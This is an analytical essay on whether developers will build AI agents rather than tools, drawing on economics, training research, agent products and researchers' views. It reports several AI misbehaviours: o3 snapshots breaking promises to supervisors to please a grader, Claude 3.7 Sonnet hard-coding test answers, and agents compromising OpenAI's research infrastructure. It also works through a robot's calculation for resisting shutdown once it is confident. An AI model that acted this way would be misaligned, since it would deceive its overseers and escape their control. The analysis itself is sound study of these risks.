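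## Why developers prefer agents to tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to win out over tools because they will be worth more money and will also be better at answering questions. If either claim is right, a developer who would rather build tools will find that expensive.

### The person as the bottleneck

Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to assess an insurance claim and an employee takes another 10 to check the result, so each claim takes 20 minutes. A model 100 times faster would cut the total to 10.1 minutes, and one 1,000 times faster would cut it only to 10.01. Any large further saving has to come from shortening or removing the employee's check.

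This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

Greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of the time that the other steps take)

The employee's check takes half of the original 20 minutes, so a better model can at most double the speed. Gwern applies the rule to firms that trade shares in fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can't make the firm more than twice as fast. Profitable firms therefore can't have many supervisors, so Gwern finds it unsurprising that Knight Capital, a trading firm, suffered a disaster with its automated trading. When such software goes wrong, people struggle to find the problem before the losses mount.

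The faster the AI, the more speed a company gains by removing the person who checks its work. With the old model, removing the 10-minute check would have cut the total time from 20 minutes to 10, doubling the speed. With the new one, it cuts the time from 10.1 minutes to 0.1, making the process 101 times faster. A company might remove the check even if the unsupervised system were worse in several other ways.

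A company that cares more about volume than delay can hire more checkers, and 100 employees can check 100 claims at once. But checking can also make up most of the cost. If the model's work on a claim costs 10 cents and the check costs $10, a cheaper model saves almost nothing.

People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes how this happened in "advanced chess", where each player is a person with a computer. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked between moves that the computer suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Chess is an easy case for replacing people, since the rules never change and everyone can see who won. An insurance employee may know something about a customer that is not in the file, so the employee's check could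 stay useful for much longer.

Gwern also thinks that advice is a substitute for what customers want. Karnofsky used Google Maps as his model of a safe and useful tool, but most people who ask it for a route would rather get there without having to drive. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, "but the pressure will always be there".

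### Choosing what to learn from

The economic argument holds even if tools are as intelligent as agents. Gwern argues that tools will usually be less intelligent, because a system that can choose what to examine learns more from the same effort.

Say an engineer wants to find which of 1,000 pressure settings is the first to make a pipe leak. Ten evenly spaced tests narrow the answer to about 90 settings. If the engineer instead chooses the tests one at a time, always trying the middle of the remaining range, ten tests find the exact setting, because each one halves the possibilities and 2^10 is 1,024.

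In active learning, an AI system chooses its own training examples. Gwern extends the idea to almost everything a network does, including choosing which part of its input to concentrate on, how long to compute, what to look up, which program to run and which experiment to try next. Statisticians have found that concentrating on the quantities that are hardest to estimate can beat an even division of effort by 50% or more.

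Much of this doesn't require the kind of goal that advanced AI is forecast to lack. Language models use a mechanism called attention to give some parts of a text more weight than others, and a model trained only for prediction does this without preferring any outcome in the world. The engineer's halving rule fits in a line of code and involves no preference about where the pipe leaks. Bengio and colleagues' predictor could also search databases without gaining a goal, if its training works as intended. A developer can therefore get part of the benefit from a system that is still close to a tool.

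Whatever depends on acting in the world, such as running the pipe tests, is harder to get without an agent. The 50% figure doesn't measure how much a current language model would gain from this. But the two arguments reinforce each other here, because the most efficient way to learn is also the one slowed most by having a person in the loop. That method bases each test on the result of the one before, so if a person needs 10 minutes to approve each test, ten tests involve 100 minutes of waiting. The ten evenly spaced tests need only one approval, since the engineer can list them all in advance.

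The same applies when a model uses software tools. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again may need 50 runs to get the program working. Approving each run would be tedious, so a user will probably approve them all at once, perhaps on a computer with no connection to anything important. Isolating the computer is a sensible precaution, but the user has still let the system take a long series of actions by itself.

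#### The proof that an agent can act as a tool

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can always decide to answer the question and do nothing else. It can therefore do whatever a tool can, and sometimes it can do something better:

Best result using answers and actions ≥ best result using answers alone

Gwern's argument holds only if the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and operates long enough to make up for what it loses by trying things out. Gwern also admits that someone could accept the proof and still think agents and tools are equally intelligent, because the proof shows only that agents are at least as intelligent as tools.

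The conditions matter a lot in practice, because the inequality compares the best possible choices, and real systems misjudge their options. Suppose that answering is worth 10 points, and that an agent could instead take any of 20 useless actions worth nothing. If it independently has a 1% chance of overrating each action enough to prefer it to answering, it has an 18% chance of choosing a useless action and averages about 8.2 points. A tool that can only answer always gets 10. So a mediocre agent can easily be worse than a tool, and the proof gives developers a reason to build agents only once they can make good ones.

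### Two simulated economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated how much agents might add to economic growth. It simulated two scenarios from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people to work and do research. In "Agent World", it can also replace them, and buying more computing hardware creates more AI workers. Across the simulations, Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by a mean of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, in which the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

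Most of the difference comes from one extra term in the formula for output:

- Tool World: output = *K*^α × (*A* × *H*)^(1 − α)
- Agent World: output = *K*^α × (*A* × (*H* + *ωN*))^(1 − α)

*K* is the stock of machines and buildings, *A* is the level of technology, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of *ω* people, and α is capital's share of output, roughly a third. If an economy with 100 million workers adds 10 million agents that each do the work of two people, its effective labour force grows to 120 million and its output rises by a factor of 1.2^(2/3), or about 13%, before any improvement in technology.

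In the model, the population grows by at most about 0.7% a year, while the number of agents can grow as fast as people buy hardware. Hardware gets 15% cheaper each year until it reaches a minimum price. Agents also do research, which raises *A*.

Sytsma calls Agent World's lead unsurprising, because the definition of Tool World ties its growth to the human population. The model also assumes that agents are safe, that the economy adapts to them without disruption, and that each agent is at least as productive as an average worker, which Sytsma notes may not be true of existing systems. The simulation therefore estimates how much agents would be worth if they worked well, and is not independent evidence that they will.

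A few extreme runs also have a large effect on the headline figures. By 2045, Agent World's economy is on average three to four times the size of Tool World's. A steady lead of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, and a lead of 2.6 points about 1.7 times as large. The average is probably higher because in some runs Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger.

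The benefit also depends on the share of researchers who are agents. When agents made up at least 90%, growth by 2045 was more than 15 points a year higher, but a share between 10% and 50% brought only small improvements. An insurance company that drops a check this year gets none of that future growth. It drops the check because each claim will then take 0.1 minutes instead of 10.1.

Sytsma also calculates that Tool World would be better for society only if its extra safety, or some other advantage outside the model, were worth at least 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP, depending on how much people dislike risk. Someone who takes the danger of extinction seriously could easily value safety that highly. But a developer that builds an agent collects the revenue and bears only a small part of the risk, so it may build one even when society would be better off with tools.

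### Goals that training adds unasked

A company could resist all these incentives, sell only a question-answering system, and still end up with a system that has a goal. In reinforcement learning, a system can score well on almost any task by working out what the grader (the automatic process that assigns the score) rewards.

A reward-seeker is a model that acts on its beliefs about the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves the same way as an obedient model, so it is hard to recognise. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got around this by making models believe that the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles and memos saying that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means,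 while the company's leaders want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped what the grader rewards and what the leaders want.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, though it needed the tool to finish its work. The researchers tried this with an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run without safety training. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

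| | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Early snapshot** | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| **Late snapshot** | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing barely changed the late snapshot's behaviour, since it had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, making the snapshot keep its promise in nine cases out of ten, even though it had also learned that the company's leaders wanted the task done.

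Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, company leaders and the law. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

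One of the two clear results came from short programming problems that the model solves in a single reply. This matters for the forecast because someone who only reads such replies is using the model as a tool. The late snapshot also nearly counts as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' test, since it changed its answers when it came to believe that different ones would earn the reward.

Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity during training. In about 5% of the sampled episodes, the model showed signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning had mentioned. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the belief experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This suggests that reinforcement learning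 won't always produce a reward-seeker, perhaps because the effect depends on how much reinforcement learning a model receives. It was a course project on a single model, so it doesn't overturn the result for o3.

#### Why such a trait would spread

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology to predict which traits become more common during training. Roughly, a trait spreads if the attempts that display it tend to score better than the others, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded. In a small simulation, a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it was correlated with good actions and rarer when it was correlated with bad ones. A trait that never appeared in any attempt couldn't spread.

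For example, suppose that 10% of a model's attempts begin with a thought about what the grader will check, and that these attempts score 0.7 on average while the rest score 0.5. If each round of training changes how common each kind is in proportion to its average score, the odds that an attempt begins with such a thought rise by a factor of 1.4 per round. After ten rounds, 76% of attempts begin that way, even though nobody rewarded the thought itself.

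The variety of training may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. If developers train a system for 100 rounds on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be strengthened in every round. If they spread the 100 rounds over 50 kinds of task, each task-specific trick gets only two rounds, while the habit of guessing what the grader wants can be strengthened in all 100. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies everywhere because it is reinforced in more situations. Developers who want a general system need varied training, so they can't easily avoid this pressure.

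These arguments still rest mostly on simple models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could show whether reward-seeking spreads in large models for the reasons given in these arguments.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, goes further and says that AIs trained to be more effective "tend to get more driven". It gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes passed tests of its code by writing the expected answers into the code, though Anthropic had not wanted it to cheat. Højmark and colleagues found that cheating and a broader interest in the grader can go together, though cheating like Claude's may be only a narrow habit. In a test of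 coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted the behaviour of the open model gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points, and that of a version trained to cheat by 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

Redwood Research gives a reason to expect a model that aims for a high score on its current task, a much smaller ambition than taking over the world. A schemer with a long-term goal also has to reason about when seeking reward serves that goal, and it may lose this extra reasoning if training never requires it. So the evidence from training counts heavily against the forecast that advanced AI will have no goals at all, but much less against the forecast that it will have no lasting goals of its own.

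### Commercial reasons against autonomy

Most software is still passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody types in it, and few accountants would pay for one that changed the figures on its own. Even a trading firm, which needs software that acts by itself, wants it to make money within limits the firm sets. Customers evidently don't value autonomy for its own sake. This is a good objection to the idea that every tool tends to become an agent, but a single advanced agent would still disprove the forecast that advanced AI will stay non-agentic, however much other software is passive.

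#### Errors in long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the job, it completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their own mistakes do better, but a company may still want a person to check the work along the way.

Whether it is worthwhile for a person to check an agent's work depends on how quickly the agent can redo it. An agent that completes a 100-step task 37% of the time needs 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If a person checks the work after every ten steps and sends back only the faulty part, the task takes about 111 steps and 11 checks. If a step takes as long as a check, checking saves a lot of time. If a step takes a second and a check takes 10 minutes, the task takes less than five minutes unsupervised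 and almost two hours with checks.

An agent can work unsupervised only if a reliable automatic test can check the finished job and failed attempts do no damage. Both conditions often hold for computer code, which the agent can run in isolation, but neither holds for sending money or treating patients. Compounding errors are therefore a strong reason for caution in finance and medicine, but often a weak one in programming.

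#### Approval and liability

Customers often want to approve an AI's decisions before they take effect. On purely financial grounds, an approval step pays for itself when:

error rate × share of errors the check catches × cost of an error > cost of the check

Suppose that checking an insurance claim costs $10 and catches 90% of errors. If the AI makes a mistake on 5% of claims and the average mistake costs $100, a check saves only $4.50 on average, so the company should drop it. If the average mistake costs $10,000, a check saves $450. But if a better model makes mistakes on only 0.1% of those claims, the check saves $9, slightly less than it costs. Companies may therefore want approval steps today but drop them as AI becomes more reliable, except where mistakes are extremely expensive.

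Liability law can make mistakes more expensive. If a court would make the company pay $50,000 for each mistake, the check saves $45 even with the better model, and the company has a reason to bring the employee back. This works best when somebody can trace the harm to the system and the company can afford to pay for it. A company with $1 billion can't pay more than that in damages, so if its agent might do $1 trillion of harm, the company would pay for at most a thousandth of it.

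## What developers have built since 2024

Over the roughly two years to the end of 2026, the leading developers have released one AI system after another that takes actions itself, although they could have sold capable AI as a tool that works out answers and leaves every action to a person. This suggests that advanced AI is not staying non-agentic.

### From moving a cursor to working in teams

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (October 2024) announced a public test of a model that could operate a computer. A developer's program, called a scaffold, sent the model screenshots and carried out its instructions, such as where to click or what to type. The developer could make the scaffold wait for a person to approve each click, but the system worked just as well without approval, and the model could then do whatever the scaffold allowed.

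In 2025, developers turned loops like this into products. OpenAI's Operator, a browsing agent released that January, clicked through websites by itself but was supposed to ask before it placed an order or sent an email. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is stricter by default and asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention to what they approve. Users can avoid the clicking by confining the agent to an isolated part of the computer or by changing a setting to turn off every request. Anthropic considers that setting unsafe in most situations and built auto mode as a safer way to skip approvals.

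*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. It grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only watches. Chat agents are at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Agents for businesses are at level 1 or 2 while a customer is designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are in use.

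By 2026, agents were working in much larger numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that before June, the coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If the staff had spent all their working time watching agents, each following one at a time, they could have seen only about a third of what the agents did. OpenAI also says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

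People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue and which models to release. They also have to help the agents a lot. Over six months, the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

#### A theorem in 30 hours

A mathematics project at Anthropic needed much less human involvement. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, a version of the proof in which a computer can check every step. Dozens of agents had written it in 11 days under one researcher. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how a team of 1,000 agents then reproduced it with general-purpose tools and a shared database. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that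 this took 30 hours.

Nobody had to check the agents' mathematics by hand, because proof-checking software rejects any step that doesn't follow. If all 1,000 agents worked throughout, they did 30,000 hours of work. Spending one minute checking each of those hours would take 500 hours, so Anthropic would have needed about 17 people checking without a break to keep up. The software makes formal proof an unusually easy job to hand over to agents. It can't detect what else an agent did while producing a correct proof, though, and Anthropic put several layers of safety controls around the team.

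Agents in teams still work best when they treat one another as tools. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that they cooperate efficiently when one sends another a well-defined request and gets a well-defined result back, but struggle when they must treat one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. For now, a team of agents is rather like the collection of AI services that Drexler predicted in 2019, although many of the agents take actions instead of giving advice.

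### How much freedom users allow

What an agent can do without approval may differ from what people let it do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on Claude Code and on the service outside developers use to access Anthropic's models.

New users of Claude Code (fewer than 50 sessions) let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. In 2012, Karnofsky imagined people similarly dropping one review after another as a tool proved reliable. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. According to Anthropic, they have stopped approving each step and now intervene when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to supervise an agent if the user is still watching.

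The median turn, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts only about 45 seconds, but the longest turns have grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily, without jumping when new models came out, so users' growing trust probably contributed as well as the models' growing ability. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks and the new users were more cautious.

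Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions, such as running code or sending a message, by agents on its service for developers. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Most agents are evidently under fairly close control. Even so, about 8,000 actions in the sample seemed irreversible, and roughly 270,000 had no visible human involvement. People were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where the agent has more to decide.

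These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude made the classifications itself. Some customers may also review an agent's work in ways that Anthropic can't see. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. The data therefore show that programmers have accepted agents, but are much weaker evidence about hospitals or banks.

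### How long a task an agent can finish

METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, is the most widely cited measure of what agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then puts a model in a scaffold with the tools it needs and has it attempt each task six times without human help. From the results, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs.

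Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the tasks that take a person 10 minutes, 60% of those that take an hour and 30% of those that take four hours. The curve through these points crosses 50% at about an hour and a half, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. It crosses 80% at a little over 20 minutes, so someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for much shorter tasks.

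Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They found that the best models had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year.

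The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months, which is close to METR's own estimate. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent runs. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may take an agent only a few hours. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

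#### How reliable the figures are

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, so METR often estimates the times instead. In January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its older set that take eight hours or more (METR, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a large systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

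Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found a different problem in the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the early part of the trend less impressive, but the best models had already passed 30 minutes by March 2025.

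A more serious objection is that real work is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the investor Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), Naam puts the 80% time horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, whereas METR's trend implies six to nine hours. METR's results on new tasks that require judgement also support the objection. When it asked models to design AI evaluations that its staff could use, none of the designs was good enough.

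Naam's figures are a good reason to doubt that agents will soon run whole research projects, though some of the tasks that employees assign may be impossible for anyone. But the figures are not evidence that AI is still a tool, because an agent that can be trusted for only nine minutes at a time still chooses and carries out its own steps in that time.

#### What the measure can't show about goals

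An agent with a long time horizon can keep choosing actions that make progress toward an assigned result, and change its approach when something fails. This ability is strong evidence that the model and its scaffold together are goal-directed.

But METR assigns the goal in these tests. Two equally skilled models would get the same time horizon even if one had no goal beyond the task and the other completed it so that people would trust it with more power. METR does not claim to tell such models apart. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, it stated that the summary was not an attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties.

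### What still waits for a person

Developers have also kept building AI that only predicts. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, and biologists decide what to do with the predictions. In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one. The model forecasts storms but cannot act on its forecasts. Search engines still mostly rank pages for people to choose from.

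These systems confirm that AI can be very useful without pursuing goals, and developers have good reason to keep building them for customers who only want predictions. But they are narrow, like Google Maps, and developers are also building agents, so these systems don't show that advanced AI in general will stay non-agentic.

General models also do a lot of work under close supervision. Even experienced users of Claude Code kept some approvals on in more than half of their sessions. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has a section for people who approve steps as the agent works, so the practice continues with the newest models.

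Requiring a user to approve each action limits what an agent can do, but doesn't remove its goal. A coding agent might propose deleting a file to make a test pass. If the user refuses, the agent looks for another way to pass the test. If the user later switches to automatic approval, the model still chooses commands for the same reasons, but they now run without the user's review. Supervised use is therefore evidence that people will stay in charge of AI's actions, but not that AI will have no goals.

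### Scoring the forecast

Karnofsky expected the typical general AI to be a tool that displays its answer and waits. Many people still use AI this way, and it may even be the most common use when measured by number of conversations. But the companies with the most capable general models sell them as agents and use them as agents in their own research, which is strong evidence against his forecast.

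Drexler's forecast has held up better. He expected agents to finish assigned jobs and people to keep making the strategic decisions, as they still do at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that businesses would limit what AI can do without supervision, and the safeguards in Anthropic's data fit that prediction. Both forecasts are compatible with AI having goals.

The forecast that it will have none scores differently under each of the four readings of "no goals":

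| Reading | Score at the end of 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **No goals at all** | False | Agents choose their steps for the results, on tasks that would take a person a day or more |
| **None beyond those that people give** | Doubtful | Most agents do assigned work, but training has produced some aims that nobody assigned |
| **No drive to survive or dominate** | Untested by this record | Neither sales nor time horizons measure it |
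| **No lasting goals across tasks** | Unrefuted but disputed | Agents mostly work on one assigned task at a time |

The forecast is about AI systems, and the system people buy includes the scaffold, so showing that the model only predicts text would not be enough to defend the first reading.

The claim that AI has only the goals people give it is better supported. A programmer who asks for a bug fix usually gets one. But Højmark and colleagues found that late snapshots of o3 often did what they believed would please the grader, even when users or company leaders wanted something else. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI also had to shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The agents might have had a purpose of their own, or breaking in might have helped with a task somebody set, so the incident is stronger evidence of a failure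 of control than of an independent goal.

People also disagree about whether current agents have lasting goals of their own. Those who suspect that they do can point out that a model's training affects every task it does. A model that has learned to seek reward will seek it on each task, even if it remembers nothing between them. *If Anyone Builds It* adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Those who doubt it reply that wanting a high score on each task is a habit rather than a long-term plan, just as a person can want to win every card game without working towards anything beyond the current one. Redwood Research's argument that training may remove long-term reasoning that a task doesn't require supports this side. So does the behaviour of Claude Code, which stops to ask for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and does so even more on complex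 tasks, though an agent with a hidden goal might ask questions too. An agent that knowingly did worse on one task to gain something in a later one would be better evidence of a lasting goal, but ordinary product data could hardly reveal this because a deliberate failure looks much like a mistake.

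## Researchers who accept the conditional claim and expect agents anyway

Several of the researchers who are most outspoken about the dangers of AI think that AI without goals would be safe, or at least much safer than agents, but they expect developers to build agents anyway. The products released since 2024 worry them because these are not the kind of AI they consider safe.

### How Bengio's position changed

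Bengio knew about the arguments for AI risk for more than a decade before he acted on them. He told Rob Wiblin, in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in April 2026, that he had read Russell's book on the subject in 2019 and had a student who pressed the arguments on him. But he wanted to feel good about his work, and he told himself that dangerous AI was far off and that people would enjoy the benefits long before it arrived. He changed his mind because of ChatGPT and worry about his children's future.

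Bengio gave his first technical answer in a blog post, *AI Scientists*, which *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* dates to 7 May 2023. He proposed systems that would resemble a theoretical physicist who reads everything and never does an experiment. They would suggest theories but have no goals and never act by themselves, so nobody would have to work out how to give a machine the right goals.

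The post did not predict that AI would be non-agentic. It suggested banning powerful autonomous AI unless its developers could prove it safe, which implies that someone might otherwise build it. Bengio expected some people to ignore safety guidelines for an advantage in war or business, and a few to do so because they want superhuman AI to replace humanity.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues gave more reasons to expect agents. They cited Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, which would justify far more investment than companies have made so far. Governments want military AI because their rivals may get it. Developers also tend to believe that work they are proud of must be good for the world. Competition between companies and countries therefore speeds up AI development and favours more autonomous systems. By then, Bengio and colleagues wanted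 their predictor to serve partly as a check on agents that others might build despite the risks.

In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that an AI can do deliberate harm on a large scale only if it has both the ability and the intention. He concentrates on goals because he thought it very unlikely that anyone would stop AI from becoming more capable, so researchers would have to remove the intention. He also told a conference in Montréal that loss-of-control scenarios "come because we build machines that are agents" (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*). If every such catastrophe requires an agent, then AI without goals can't cause one, which is the conditional claim.

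When Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, his immediate plan was still to build a non-agentic predictor. But he ended *Introducing LawZero* with a further aim, to find out whether the predictor could be the foundation of agents that have no bad intentions in the first place. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* that by January 2026 Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" because he had become very confident that people can build AI without hidden goals. The progress of agents had not surprised him. He had said at Davos a year earlier that companies were pouring resources into agents because they could make "the fast buck" there.

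In the April 2026 interview, Wiblin asked whether Scientist AI was meant to be indifferent to the state of the world and unable to act. Bengio said he could have explained it better. He said he had talked so much about safe predictors that he had said too little about how they would help when "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals".

Bengio has accepted the conditional claim and rejected the forecast that advanced AI will stay non-agentic ever since he began writing about the danger. In 2023 his remedy was AI that only proposes theories, but by 2026 he was designing an agent. His greatest fear has also changed. Now that he sees a way to prevent accidental loss of control, he thinks it is probably less likely than a small group of people using AI to set up a worldwide dictatorship. That would be misuse, which the conditional claim doesn't cover.

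Bengio gives no probability of catastrophe. He told Wiblin that even a 1% chance is unacceptable, and also that he may be wrong and everything may turn out fine. In his September 2026 post *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, he says that the misbehaviour of recent agents was "not inevitable" and that governance and a different training method can correct it. Two months later he told CBS News (2026) that "We're racing towards huge dangers". These statements are compatible because he expects agents if the present course continues, but thinks that people can change it.

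### Russell, Bostrom, Carlsmith and Aguirre

Other well-known researchers expect agents too, but they don't all trust goal-less AI as much as Bengio does.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell attributes the danger to machines that pursue a fixed objective, such as a robot that disables its off switch so that it can fetch coffee. That supports the conditional claim, though Russell has also warned that a question-answering machine may have an objective. If its designers reward it for quick and accurate answers, it could gain by seizing more computing power, or by controlling its users so that they ask easy questions. He expects machines with objectives because AI researchers have long defined intelligence as success in achieving objectives, and because such machines would be enormously valuable.

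Russell wants to keep the agent and change what it aims at. His solution, as Bengio summarises it, is a machine that estimates its uncertainty about what people want and acts cautiously because of it. Suppose the coffee robot sees a person reach for its switch. It estimates a 30% chance that the person has noticed a danger it missed, and that ignoring the danger would be as bad as losing ten cups of coffee. The expected value of carrying on is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3 cups, and the value of being off is zero, so the robot does better to let the person switch it off. This works only while the robot is unsure enough. If it became 99% confident that the person was mistaken, carrying on would be worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 cups, so it would do better to carry on.

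Nick Bostrom accepts less of the conditional claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considers Karnofsky's idea of tool AI and finds two problems with a tool that searches for solutions at a superhuman level. It might find a solution that meets the user's criteria in a disastrous way. The search might also involve planning, and the best plan for finding a solution could include acquiring more computers. Bostrom concludes that it may be better to build agents on purpose than to let something like an agent emerge by accident from a powerful search. He doesn't estimate how likely agents are, but he worries that people would be unable to resist building them. His objection applies more to systems that plan than to a predictor that only judges whether statements are true.

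*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is about AI systems that have advanced abilities, make and carry out plans, and understand what power over people would let them do. Its argument doesn't apply to AI without goals, so Carlsmith's case for worry depends on somebody building agents. He expects this to happen because planning is useful, the available training methods may produce it, and it may arise as a by-product of sophistication.

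He put the chance that such systems will be feasible by 2070 at 65%, and the chance of strong incentives to build them, if they are feasible, at 80%, which gives a 52% chance of both. After including four further steps, among them that the systems seek power and that people fail to stop them, he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5%. He later raised this to more than 10%. On his original figures, the chance of catastrophe would be only about one in ten even if such systems were feasible and there were strong incentives to build them.

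Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, is the most hopeful about tools. *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues that AI tools could provide most of the benefits people want from AI. Aguirre thinks the most dangerous systems are those that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and says companies are racing to build them. Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, also campaigns for tool AI, but he uses the term more loosely than Karnofsky did. In a 2025 CNBC interview, he was willing to include a self-driving car if its makers could guarantee its reliability.

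| | Would AI without goals be safe? | Why expect agents? | How confident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio** | Yes, apart from misuse and honest mistakes | Profit, military rivalry and customers' demand | Says they are already here |
| **Russell** | Mostly, but a question-answerer may have an objective | The field's aims and the money at stake | Treats objectives as normal |
| **Bostrom** | Doubtful for a powerful planner | Competition, and searches that turn into planning | Gives no figure |
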